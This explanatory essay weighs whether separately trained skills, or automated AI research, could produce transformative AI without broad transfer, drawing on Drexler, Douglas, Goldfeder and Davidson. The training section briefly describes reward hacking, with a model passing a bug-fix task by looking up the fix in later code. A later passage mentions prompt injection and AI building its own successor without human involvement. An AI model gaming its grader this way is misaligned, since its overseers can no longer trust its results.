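# Whether narrow, task-specific training can yield transformative AI without broad transfer

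## What the question asks

AI companies improve their models largely by training them on particular kinds of task, and the models tend to be much better at those tasks than at others that people find no harder. Transformative AI is AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Researchers disagree about whether enough training on separate skills could produce AI that transforms the economy or automates research, even if training on one task does little to improve performance on others.

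In September 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, entered its models in the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where student teams have five hours to solve twelve problems. GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model together solved all twelve, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. The best human team solved eleven. In a statement reproduced by the blogger Willison (2025), an OpenAI researcher wrote that the company had not trained any model specifically for the contest.

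GPT-5 was much less impressive at the work of a junior banker. It scored 43.7% on OpenAI's internal benchmark of investment-banking tasks, such as building an Excel model that links a company's three financial statements. A month after the contest, *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload* (El Chmouri, 2025) reported that more than 100 former bankers were building financial models for OpenAI's training at $150 an hour, under instructions that specified even margin sizes and italics for percentages. By March 2026 a newer model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 87.3% on the same benchmark. *Introducing ChatGPT for Excel and new financial data integrations* (OpenAI, 2026) links the gain to close work with people in the industry. Reading a laboratory's microscope slides would need yet another round of training. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Dwarkesh, 2025) describes a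 biologist who has to judge whether a dot is a macrophage (an immune cell) or only looks like one.

### A definition by effects

The term "transformative AI" owes its usual meaning to Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Roughly, he means AI that brings on a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. He also gives a more detailed definition with three alternatives, any one of which is enough:

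- AI systems could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing some other technology that then drives such a transition.
- They could perform, at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages.
- An AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself become the main driver.

Karnofsky writes that a system can qualify as transformative "despite lacking many abilities humans have", and that its impact may come from a fairly small number of domains in which it outperforms people. One of his examples is AI that speeds up a few very important areas of science but is limited everywhere else. The Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* distinguishes the term from artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence because it is defined by a system's effects on the world rather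 than by its capabilities. Whether AI with large gaps in its competence could have effects on that scale is therefore a question of fact that the definition doesn't settle.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found the term "transformative AI" too loose and split it into three grades. All three involve change that no motivated group could practically reverse. "Narrowly transformative" AI would bring such change mainly to one domain, as nuclear weapons did to warfare; they think wider use of existing surveillance technology might qualify. Plain "transformative" AI would change most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Only "radically transformative" AI would shift the measures of human progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Karnofsky's transformative AI corresponds to this top grade, which is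 also the kind of AI at issue in the dispute over narrow training.

"Narrow" can describe either an AI's effects or its training. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use it for effects, but the dispute here is about narrow training, which could still have very wide effects. They also point out that no technology clearly produced the industrial revolution alone. A cluster of technologies seems to have done so, and AI may also turn out to be a cluster.

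### How developers train a model

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. Developers train the model in stages by adjusting these weights.

The network is first pretrained on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. At each point it predicts what comes next, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual continuation more likely. Nobody chooses a particular job for it to learn, but a model that has learned to continue accounting textbooks and forum threads about broken formulas has also learned a good deal about spreadsheets, without ever having used one.

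In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on worked examples, such as a banker's step-by-step record of how she built a valuation, and the weights shift towards reproducing them. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the field for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, report that developers can train on a single good example. That makes the method practical where good work is easy to produce but hard to grade reliably.

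In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model has to find the solution itself. It gets a task and a set of permitted actions and makes several attempts. An automatic grader scores each attempt, and the algorithm changes the weights to make the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful ones. Practitioners call the simulated workplace or problem, with its tools and grader, an RL environment, and an industry now supplies them. One of Barber and Denain's examples is a clone of Excel in which the model must turn raw data into a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution.

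The model learns from differences between attempts. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), one algorithm of this type, compares each attempt's score with the average of its group. Suppose the model tries the pivot table eight times and succeeds twice, scoring 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The average is 0.25, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure −0.25 (GRPO then rescales these values by the spread of the scores), and training makes attempts like the two successes more likely. If all eight attempts fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The tasks therefore have to be ones the model sometimes completes. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

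Graders can also fail. A model may earn a high score without doing the task as intended, which developers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may look up the fix in a later version of the code.

The current wave of this training began with o1, which OpenAI trained through practice on mathematics and code problems with checkable answers. Developers have since extended the method to office work such as expense reports, customer databases and spreadsheets. Task-specific training means training, by examples or by practice, on material built to teach one skill or job.

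### Transfer and its neighbours

Transfer occurs when training on some tasks improves performance on others that were not part of the training. The banking benchmark contains a possible case. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* lists scores of 68.4% for GPT-5.2, 79.3% for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and 87.3% for GPT-5.4, in which the company had put particular effort into spreadsheets, presentations and documents. If practice at coding produced the eleven-point gain from GPT-5.2 to the coding model, that is transfer. We can't tell from the scores whether it did, because the two models may differ in other ways, including how much spreadsheet work each one saw. Coding and spreadsheet work are also fairly similar. Broad transfer reaches tasks unlike the trained ones in content, format and kind of reasoning. An example would be coding practice that also made the model better at recognising macrophages.

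Out-of-distribution generalisation means good performance on inputs or tasks that differ in kind from the training data. For example, a model trained only on tidy workbooks generalises this way if it also handles scanned ledgers full of handwritten corrections. The term doesn't specify what caused the good performance. To establish transfer, an experimenter has to compare the model with and without the training in question.

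If transfer is weak, what a system can do depends heavily on coverage, the share of important tasks for which suitable training data or practice environments exist. Coverage can be thin even where data looks plentiful. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, gives the example of a developer that has finished Excel models but no record of how an analyst builds one. Patchy coverage with little transfer would lead to uneven capability, often called jaggedness, where a system is superhuman at some tasks and poor at others that people find similar or easier.

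Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to acquire a skill. A model has low sample efficiency if it needs thousands of examples to learn a bank's house style, which a trainee may pick up from a handful of old deals. Forethought suspects that low sample efficiency and poor generalisation are intertwined, since both leave a system weak wherever data is scarce.

On-the-job learning, or continual learning, is lasting improvement from experience and feedback during use, without a purpose-built training run. If a manager tells a junior analyst once that the firm counts leases as debt, she will still count them that way next month, and will probably apply the point to cases the manager never mentioned. A model can follow the same instruction while the text is in its context, but that alone doesn't change its weights.

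A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes. The figure applies to the kind of task used to measure it, so a model with uneven capability may have a long horizon in software and a short one in bookkeeping.

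### Three readings

"Narrow training" can describe quite different futures, and evidence for one of them may be worth little for another.

The oldest version of the idea is a large collection of specialist systems. One reads slides, another drafts contracts, a third drives lorries, and together they do what none could do alone. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone allow for this route to radical change. They describe many separate "services" that collectively perform all economically relevant tasks, as an alternative to a single system of human-level intelligence. No service has to transfer anything to another, but someone has to build enough of them and combine their work.

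Today's large developers are closer to building one model that trains on a great many tasks. On this reading, training on one task does little to improve performance on others, so the model's breadth is the sum of the tasks its developers trained it on, although users may see a general assistant. Unlike the collection of specialists, a single model can read a contract and then correct the spreadsheet that depends on it. But whether it can combine two skills it never practised together is a question about transfer, so even this approach probably needs a little transfer.

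On the remaining reading, the systems need specialist competence only in AI research. Developers would concentrate their task-specific training on designing, running and interpreting machine-learning experiments, and the resulting systems would take over the improvement of AI. Forethought expects this to lead to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems accelerate AI progress by improving AI software, with little growth in computing hardware. The systems would learn other occupations later, after inventing a better way to learn. They might know nothing about macrophages or leases at the start, and their success would not depend on whether anyone could have trained AI for every job in the economy one at a time.

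### Networks and learning algorithms

That last reading depends on the distinction between a trained network and the learning algorithm that produced it, which is the procedure that turns data into weights. The algorithm can transfer to a new task even when the network does not. A network that has learned chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero, the game-playing program from Google DeepMind, mastered both games by using the same learning algorithm to train a separate network for each. Forethought's other examples include the Transformer, the network design behind current language models. Researchers developed it for text and later applied it to images, audio and robot control, but a Transformer trained only on text cannot label a photograph.

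Poor transfer between a network's skills therefore doesn't show that its learning algorithm is limited to those skills. Even if an algorithm works in every domain, a network trained with it may not be versatile, and we still wouldn't know how much data each new subject would take. AlphaZero had the exact rules of each game, could play itself as many times as needed, and got a definite result from every game, but few jobs offer similar conditions.

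*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction, sorting definitions of AGI by whether a system can already do a range of tasks or can learn to do them. The paper argues that AI doesn't need to be general to be extremely useful, because people are useful and, on its account, they are specialised too, though very good at acquiring new specialities within the range that evolution equipped them for. This supports specialisation through a fast learner. It gives much less support to building a large stock of skills that each take a slow learner a great deal of practice.

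### Why no current model is a clean test

Present-day systems start from broad pretraining, which complicates almost all the evidence they provide on this question. Older game-playing programs were closer to a pure test of training without transfer. Willison quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who recalls that researchers would spend years on an AI that mastered one narrow domain, such as Go, poker or the video game Dota, and did little else. Brown writes that the model tested on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad was instead a general reasoning model.

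This makes evidence for and against task-specific training harder to interpret. When a model becomes good at valuations after a few thousand practice tasks, the practice may have taught it the skill, or may have brought out and made more reliable what it had already absorbed from textbooks and filings. The result therefore doesn't show that task-specific training can succeed without transfer. Likewise, if practice on one task doesn't improve performance on another, that shows only that the later stage of training transferred poorly. The model still relies on pretraining, which is useful because it carries over to so many tasks. For current models, the question becomes how much transfer developers need beyond what pretraining already provides.

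People tend to give one of three answers. Some think that enough separately trained skills will transform the economy. Others, including Forethought, think that automating AI research is enough because the rest will follow from it. The third answer, Dwarkesh's, is that broad transfer and learning on the job are indispensable, and that no set of pre-trained skills can replace them. The three groups disagree about how far training on one kind of task carries over to others, how much it would cost to cover the tasks that matter, and whether systems built this way can do engineering and research.

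## The view that enough separately trained skills add up

On this view, developers can train on each task separately until they have covered most of the work that matters, even if training on one task does nothing for the next. Transfer would save money, but a developer with enough data, practice tasks and patience could do without most of it.

### Services that span the space of tasks

Drexler (2019) gave the fullest version of this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He described advanced AI as a growing set of services that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and called the end state comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. No single system has to do everything, because one of the services develops new ones. That service would take a request, ask for clarification, propose a design,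 build and test a system, then monitor and upgrade it in use. People could use it to get a system for a task that nobody had yet automated, which is much of what they want from a general intelligence. In his slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), he wrote that comprehensiveness plays the role in CAIS that generality plays in AGI.

Drexler assumed that transfer was weak. Researchers at the time had trouble getting a network to apply what it had learned in one game even to similar games, so he saw little reason to train one undifferentiated system on conversation, driving and AI research together. Instead of relying on transfer, he proposed reusing components. A self-driving car that learns about people only from roads will rarely see a child run after a ball, although this happens all the time on playgrounds. A separate component trained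 in depth on human behaviour would cover such cases, and engineers could make its knowledge available to both cars and household robots by connecting it to each.

He pictures tasks as points in a space where similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers a region of the space like a tile, with larger tiles for more general services, and the gaps are tasks that no service handles yet. The picture also suggests a way to route work. A neural network can turn the description of a task into a list of numbers, a vector t, and represent each service as a vector s in the same space. The system then computes how closely the two point in the same direction:

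cosine similarity = (t · s) / (|t| |s|)

The value is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and usually close to 0 for two random vectors in a space of many dimensions. The task goes to the services that score highest. Search on this scale was already practical in 2019, when one algorithm that Drexler cites could find 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds. But the nearest service may still do the task poorly. For example, a system trained on British tax returns might be the closest match for a question about Brazilian ones. Drexler suggests training the vectors so that distance predicts performance, which would require records of how well many services had done on many tasks.

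When no existing service covers a task, slower ones take over. An automated procedure adapts or trains a model for the new task, which takes extra data, computing and time at first. If that fails, AI research systems can search for a different network design or training method. This part of the scheme relies on something close to generality, since a procedure that can produce a working model for almost any new task has to cope with tasks unlike those its builders had in mind. Drexler argues that automation will reach this point because AI research consists of human tasks and, by hypothesis, advances in AI will let people automate all human tasks bit by bit. The conclusion follows, but critics of the coverage view dispute something close to that hypothesis.

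Large language models later complicated this view. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticises the report for neglecting foundation models, the broadly pretrained models that developers adapt to many uses. Its author had come away from the report picturing developers training a new model from scratch for every task in the economy. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, by a long-time reader of his work, lists the trend towards very big models among the important questions on which Drexler says little.

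By 2023 he had partly revised his view. He wrote that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but language models showed that one general technology could provide many different ones. He accepted that this weakened, but did not refute, his argument that a single broad system would be more complicated than a set of services. He still thought the services model fitted reality well, because developers specialise their general models through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and prompts. On his revised view, starting from a general model makes specialisation easy.

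### Solving one problem at a time

An economic version of the argument, called "reinforcement learning (RL)-as-a-service", appeared in 2025. A company picks a problem that customers will pay to have solved. Experts build a benchmark and training tasks for it, and the company trains a language model on them until it performs well, then moves on to the next problem.

The main attraction of training skills separately is reliability. For decades, machine-learning researchers have found that enough data from a task gives high performance on that task. It is much less certain that practice at mathematics will make a model a better lawyer, and the large gains in olympiad mathematics did not bring gains of that size in other fields. A cautious investor would therefore pay for legal training data. Specialised models may also be smaller and cheaper to run, and a private dataset is harder for a competitor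 to copy than a training method, which tends to spread between laboratories. Some advocates add that specialised systems would be safer.

The argument is weaker on development cost. Suppose each of n separately built specialists costs C, for a total of nC. A shared general model costs S to build, and each task then costs a further r, for a total of S + nr. The shared model is cheaper whenever S is less than n(C − r), so specialists are cheaper for a handful of tasks, but the shared model is cheaper for thousands if r is well below C. RL-as-a-service already relies on a shared base, because it starts from a pretrained language model, but it does not depend on r falling further as more tasks are trained. If skills transferred well, the thousandth task would be much cheaper to teach than the tenth, but the coverage view requires only that the thousandth be affordable.

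The premise about data and performance also applies less widely than the slogan suggests. It holds best for new tasks drawn from the same source as the training tasks, and benchmarks usually measure performance on such tasks. OpenAI's gains on its investment-banking benchmark are an example. But bankers also get requests that nobody thought to include in a benchmark, and a high score is weak evidence that a model can handle them.

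### Douglas on office work

In May 2025, two Anthropic researchers applied the same reasoning to office work as a whole in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Sholto Douglas, who was working on scaling up reinforcement learning, said that "the current suite of algorithms are sufficient to automate white collar work", provided that developers have enough of the right kinds of data. He thought this would hold even if algorithmic progress stalled, which he didn't expect. Trenton Bricken's forecast explicitly did not depend on transfer. He expected these jobs to be automated within five years even if the models had no general intelligence and developers had to "hand spoon every single task" to them.

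They reasoned that collecting the data would cost very little compared with the salaries paid for office work. A developer can also run as many copies of a trained model as its hardware allows, whereas a bank that trains a junior analyst gets only one analyst. Drexler had made the same calculation in 2019, noting that if N copies share what they learn, the cost of training per copy falls as 1/N. Instruction that would be too expensive for one employee can therefore make sense for a model.

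Patel doubted the claim and asked what data Douglas had in mind. Douglas described a range of possibilities. If developers could pretrain a model on recordings of "every screen in America", it would start with some grasp of most office tasks. It could then practise long tasks with outcomes that are easy to check, such as whether a website stays up and whether people like it. A model without that start might never earn a reward on such a task, so its developers would have to reward many small steps, which is slow and laborious. Good recordings can therefore replace some of the hand-built practice, and Douglas described a similar trade-off between paying people for guidance and paying for more computing. His claim depends heavily on having enough data, but he gave no estimate of how much would be enough.

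Other remarks in the interview narrow the claim further. Douglas said that reinforcement learning had conclusively produced expert reliability only in competitive programming and mathematics, and that models struggled when a task was vague or needed much exploration. The 2026 banking results suggest that it has since succeeded in more areas. Douglas also granted that there was no evidence that models learn as quickly from data as people do.

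The claim covers only office work. Douglas attributed the lag in robotics mainly to missing data, because no record of human movement is as large as the public record of programmers' work. He described a possible "pretty terrible decade" in which people lose office jobs before robotics and biology have improved material life. Fully automating office work would count as transformative under Karnofsky's wage test if the automated tasks made up more than half of the world's wages in 2016. It would be an enormous change even if it did not meet that threshold.

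### Whether specialisation beats generality

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, go further than Douglas and argue that specialists will outperform generalists, because any system has limited resources and does better by concentrating them. They compare this with evolution, where an organism that can live in several environments rarely has the best combination of traits for any one of them.

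The mathematical support is the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, if we average over all possible problems and give each the same weight, every method does equally well. For example, a rule might see the first two digits of a three-digit binary sequence and guess the third. One rule always repeats the second digit, and another always picks the opposite. Whatever the first two digits are, the third is 0 in one sequence and 1 in another, so these rules, like any others, are right for four of the eight possible sequences. But if the digits record whether it rained on successive days, repeating the second digit is the better rule, because wet days tend to follow wet days.

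The theorem therefore counts against a method that is best at every possible problem, and the paper is right to use it against definitions of AGI that broad. It doesn't show that a specialist must beat a generalist at the tasks people care about. Those tasks are a tiny and highly structured part of all possible problems, like the rain records among the sequences. They share language, physical objects and cause and effect, and a method that exploits what they share may do well at all of them. The paper acknowledges that better performance requires assumptions about the class of problems, but the theorem doesn't limit how broad a useful class can be. The paper also argues that a finite budget spread over infinitely many tasks leaves nothing for each. This argument has the same weakness, because nobody is trying to train a model on infinitely many tasks.

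The paper has a better argument in negative transfer, where training on one task makes a system worse at another. Training adjusts a network's weights, and if contract drafting pushes a weight up while poetry pushes it down, the changes partly cancel. A small network may not have the spare capacity to keep the tasks separate. Goldfeder and colleagues think it plausible that a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry would fold proteins less well than a specialist, unless it "internally recovers specialization" by sending different inputs to different parts of itself. That exception weakens the argument considerably, because some large models already work this way, so one general-purpose product could provide the specialisation the paper calls for.

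The goal that Goldfeder and colleagues set for AI research also fits badly with the idea that training on enough separate skills can replace transfer. They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They measure progress by how fast the AI acquires new skills. They reject testing against a fixed list of skills because the list would never end, and a developer who tried to train on every item would face the same problem. For fast adaptation they look to self-supervised learning, in which a system learns general structure from unlabelled data, and to world models, internal simulations that allow a system to plan for tasks it has not practised. Both carry knowledge to new tasks, so Goldfeder and colleagues concede much of the opposing case on the need for transfer.

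### What AlphaFold changed

The paper's main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Its developers designed both the network and the training around this one problem, and it was far more accurate than earlier methods. It is a clearer example of narrow training than any language model because it was not pretrained on general text. Biologists previously relied on slow laboratory experiments to determine these shapes, but for many proteins they can now start with a good prediction.

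Those same experiments supplied the training data. Decades of laboratory work had produced a public collection of known structures in a standard form, and developers could check their predictions against it. Most tasks in the economy have no comparable collection of data.

Protein structure is also a small part of medical research. Drexler lists the kinds of work involved, including developing techniques, running experiments, allocating money, managing projects, treating patients and regulating the results. AlphaFold contributes to one item on his list, modelling biological systems. People still have to choose a protein worth studying, check the predictions that matter, find a molecule that acts on the protein and test it in patients. If finding the structure took one year of an eleven-year project, a perfect and instant prediction would still leave ten years of work.

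Drexler would automate those stages too, with a separate system for each and others to coordinate them. AlphaFold makes it plausible that this can work stage by stage. It also suggests that counting superhuman specialists is a poor way to predict their combined effect, because that effect depends heavily on the slowest remaining stage. Some stages would stay slow even with excellent AI. Douglas pointed out to Patel that the time a cell takes to grow limits how fast a model can improve at biology.

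### Many specialised datasets, one model

When a developer trains one model on practice tasks from tax, contract law and chip design, only the data is specialised. A firm with an excellent tax dataset can sell it to a large AI company that trains this way, whose model will then handle tax about as well as the firm's own model would, along with everything else it does. The firm's model would then have to compete on price. A private dataset protects a specialist firm only while the firm refuses to sell it and nobody else can build an equivalent.

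The approach works only if the skills don't interfere with one another, and in large models they probably interfere very little. A larger network has more room to keep unrelated skills apart. Some networks also contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a routing component that sends each piece of text to only a few of them. Drexler describes a translation system of this kind whose experts started with the same design and specialised in different features of language during training, although nobody had assigned them roles.

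Larger models may also share more of what they learn between tasks. Bricken and Douglas told Patel about interpretability research at Anthropic which found that smaller models tend to use separate neurons for different languages, while larger ones represent more of the same concepts in a common form. Two tasks that depend on the same concept can then strengthen the same part of the network instead of competing for space. But this evidence concerns one idea expressed in several languages, and tax and chip design have much less in common than English and French.

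Some apparent interference between skills may be neglect. A company that spends a year building coding tasks has less time and computing for creative writing, and its next model may write disappointing fiction for that reason alone. The technical case for separate specialists is strongest for the smallest and cheapest models, which have limited capacity. Even then, a small model trained on a narrow dataset can easily learn the quirks of its benchmark, and the models that count as small keep growing as computing gets cheaper.

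A lack of interference is a much weaker property than transfer, because a model could retain a thousand skills without any of them helping another. The coverage view requires only a lack of interference for tasks that each use one trained skill.

### Work that does not divide cleanly

Suppose developers train one robot as a plumber and another as an electrician, and a householder gets an electric shock whenever she turns on the tap. The plumbing robot finds nothing wrong with the pipes. The electrician robot has practised on sockets and fuse boxes, but never on a tap. Each may be excellent at its trade and still miss the fault. A thousand skills can combine in 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Most of these will never matter, but developers can't know in advance which ones will.

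One reply is to add a coordinator, such as a diagnostic service that could treat the shock as a symptom and call in both robots. Human organisations already work like this, and Drexler argues that the person who manages a chemical plant needs only a limited part of what its chemists and accountants know. He also relies on shared experience. If N robots learn from one another's failures, and their developer corrects each new error promptly, any one robot has at most a 1/N chance of encountering a given error. With 100,000 robots in service, one household gets the shock and the others benefit from the correction. This works well for faults that recur, but it doesn't help with a fault that occurs only once, and somebody still has to recognise that the failure revealed a gap.

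Developers could also train one robot in both trades. A sceptic will reply that a few mergers on this scale produce a robot that does everything, which is just general AI under another name. The claim that AI trained this way could be transformative allows for that, since the definition doesn't limit how general a system can be. Whether the robot needs transfer depends on how it finds the fault. Coverage is enough if it has practised on electrified taps. If it has to combine its two trades for the first time, it needs some transfer, though much less than a model would need to get from coding to work on macrophages.

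Engineering design is a harder case. Ten people who design a complicated device together have to keep explaining things to one another until much of their knowledge of the project overlaps. A hundred people with a tenth of the time each would probably fail, because none of them would understand enough of the whole. The best solution to a problem with a laser may be a different algorithm, and trouble with a programmable chip may show that the team misunderstood what its users needed. A specialist who sees only the laser's specifications is unlikely to find either answer.

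Drexler replies that design already consists of separate tasks. In his scheme, one system discusses the client's wishes and another turns them into technical specifications. Others generate candidate designs, simulate them and score the results, and a shared library stores what works. A single all-purpose designer would have to do all of this too, and "hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away". He is right that the work must be done either way, but the objection is about how much each part must know to do its work well. For example, a search through laser designs won't find a better algorithm unless someone has allowed the algorithm to vary.

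This objection is weaker against the single-model variant, because a model trained on optics, algorithms and chip design can apply all three to the same problem without coordinating with other systems. The model may still need practice on whole projects to notice that a laser problem is really an algorithm problem, and such projects are the kind of long task with a checkable outcome that Douglas had in mind. But whole projects are scarcer than their parts and take longer to grade, and a model trained this way learns nothing from them if it never succeeds at one. Where developers can't get enough projects, they need either a model that recombines its skills unaided or a better way to train on the few they have. In Drexler's scheme, the services that do AI research would look for that better way.

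## The view that automating AI research is enough

Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, made the case for automating AI research first in a report of 8 September 2026. His argument has three steps:

1. Developers use targeted training to make AI about as good as people at AI research, even if it remains poor at most other work.
2. The AI researchers improve AI software, which makes them better researchers still. As progress accelerates, they find a learning algorithm at least as sample-efficient as people are.
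3. AI that learns this way picks up the remaining jobs quickly, from the kind of messy experience that a human trainee gets.

Davidson agrees that automating the whole economy with today's methods would take a huge amount of data, but he expects it to happen with better methods. He thinks the AI that eventually learns pharmacy will need no more instruction than a new pharmacist does, so nobody will have to collect millions of examples of a pharmacist at work.

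Some people in the industry expect the first step soon. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) estimates at least a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor, with no human involvement, by the end of 2028.

Davidson places the start of the explosion at "AI-human parity", when a company would make about as much research progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. The AIs would be faster, more numerous and more knowledgeable than people, but they would probably still need far more data to learn anything new. Today's language models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as many tokens (words and pieces of words) as a person ever processes. People would therefore keep doing the parts of research for which little data exists. Davidson guesses that people and AIs together might supply ten times as much intellectual labour as people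 alone. If labour accounts for about half of research progress and computing for the rest, software progress would speed up by a factor of 10^0.5, or roughly three.

### Shortages of data, and when they matter

An AI company can run short of data in different ways, and Davidson separates three of them:

- Quantity: the company needs more of what it already has, such as more coding problems of the same difficulty.
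- Quality: it has data on the right skill but needs better examples, such as an expert's worked solution in place of a student's.
- Coverage: it has nothing on the skill at all. It may own no data on how to run the machines in a factory, for example.

He also expects three overlapping phases. In the first, developers continue to scale up training until AI matches people at AI research. The second is a software intelligence explosion, during which AI may improve much more slowly at jobs unrelated to research. In the third, AI spreads through the economy and learns thousands of occupations from data about each.

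Davidson is least optimistic about data in the phase before the explosion. The supply of good internet text already limits the gains from larger pretraining runs. Code is abundant, but there are few records of research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running. He also accepts that reinforcement learning on one task still seems to improve performance on others fairly little. If that continues, developers may have to create training data for most parts of the research workflow, by recording researchers' screens or building RL environments that "tile the space of AI R&D tasks". He thinks this could significantly delay the automation of AI research.

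The first step of the plan may therefore require the coverage approach after all, though for one occupation instead of thousands. AI companies are unusually well placed to attempt it. The work happens in their own offices, so they can see where a model fails and ask their staff to write a demonstration or a better grader. But the supply of experts can still limit them. Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds RL environments that train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published by the AI publication Transformer, he says that a limited number of people are good enough at such attacks to design the tasks. He warns that companies that try to go too fast will "just produce slop".

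Davidson doesn't expect the quantity of data to matter much once the explosion is under way, though he does expect problems with its coverage and quality. Software progress means getting the same capability from less computing and less data, so it doesn't depend on a growing supply of data. Researchers can also reuse one dataset in many experiments.

### Ideas without textbooks

A current model understands the Transformer because it has read millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and programs about it. If AI researchers invent something better, there will at first be only a few papers on it, all written by AIs. A good human researcher could learn the idea from those papers, but a model that needs thousands of varied examples could not. Davidson calls this disadvantage the "paradigm tax". AI might match people at using the ideas it learned from them, then fall behind when research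 depends on ideas that AIs invented.

The AIs could write the missing tutorials. This would take a lot of computing, and models often learn less well from text written by AI than from text written by people. A company could also avoid ideas that its models would struggle to learn, but it would miss some of the best ones. Either way, progress slows until the AIs find learning methods that work without a large literature. Davidson expects them eventually to master new ideas faster than people do, because they can read everything on a subject and practise across thousands of copies at once.

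The slowdown in data quality has a different cause. Much of today's best training data comes from skill that people already have. Developers pay a banker to write down how she builds a valuation, or train the model to reproduce a complicated piece of human-built software. Once AI is better than the banker, her demonstrations are no longer much help. The AI then has to produce examples better than any it has seen, perhaps by thinking about each problem for much longer than usual and training on the result.

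Davidson thinks this will be harder but possible, because setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. Human experts already build environments for tasks they couldn't complete themselves. He adds that in many areas training data is already close to the level of the best human work. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the added difficulty probably has only a small effect, which counts in favour of a fast explosion.

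### Delay without a halt

Davidson gives a numerical example of how data problems might slow the explosion without stopping it from accelerating. In the example, AI without these problems would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If data problems make both stages 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second takes one and a half, which is still a quarter as long.

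This works only if the handicap is about the same at every stage. If the later stage took six times as long as before instead of one and a half times, both stages would last six months and there would be no acceleration. Davidson expects an equal handicap because every new idea arrives without textbooks, and AI above human level never has better human work to copy. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish how large the handicap is. Ideas further from anything people have written about might be harder to teach than the ones before them. Davidson would be surprised if the two slowdowns made the explosion take more than twice as long, but he bases this on judgement rather than a fitted model.

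A reader's comment on Forethought's newsletter raises a more basic worry. Research taste at a moving frontier has to be learned from a small number of recent examples. If good research depends on that taste, AI may need to learn about as efficiently as people before an explosion can begin, and the second step of the argument would then require the very result it is supposed to produce. (Patel, relatedly, doubts whether such researchers could find the missing algorithm at all.) The report partly answers this by saying that people would keep doing the parts of research with little data, and that without people the AIs would get by through constant testing and enormous amounts of computing. Davidson grants that those parts would slow progress considerably.

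### Whether learning algorithms transfer

The last step depends on Davidson's claim that we should expect a learning algorithm developed in one domain to work in very different ones if it doesn't look highly specialised to the first. His evidence is AlphaZero, the Transformer and the human brain. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savannah, yet people can use it to do string theory.

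AlphaZero and the Transformer show that one algorithm can succeed in many subjects when it has plenty of data in each. AlphaZero had unlimited practice games, and image models train on huge collections of pictures. This only partly supports the view that automating AI research is enough. For AI to learn pharmacy from a few months of experience, the algorithm's sample efficiency would also have to carry over to new subjects. An algorithm could learn coding from few examples because it exploits something about code, and still need millions of examples to learn anything else.

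Human learning is the only evidence for that stronger claim, but it is impressive evidence. People learn to drive in about 20 hours, although humans did not evolve to drive. People may learn such skills quickly partly because they designed cars, writing and office work, along with the lessons that teach them, for human learners. But people have also learned the laws of physics, which nobody designed to be learnable. An AI that learned in a similar way would also benefit because people built jobs around human abilities.

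Davidson lists several ways AI might reach human sample efficiency. Automated AI researchers could improve training algorithms, generate practice data from a few real examples, or search for an entirely new approach. They could also improve in-context learning, where a model learns from material in its input while its weights stay fixed. He is more confident about this route than about better training from scratch, because in-context learning already needs far fewer examples. He thinks it would require models to keep their working notes as internal numerical states, called "neuralese", instead of words.

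In that case the learning algorithm would be inside a trained network. Davidson's argument relies on the contrast between algorithms and trained networks, and it isn't clear which of the two such an algorithm would resemble. Davidson acknowledges in a footnote that this is "a bit of an in-between case". A network trained to learn quickly from coding and mathematics might learn slowly from a conversation with a patient.

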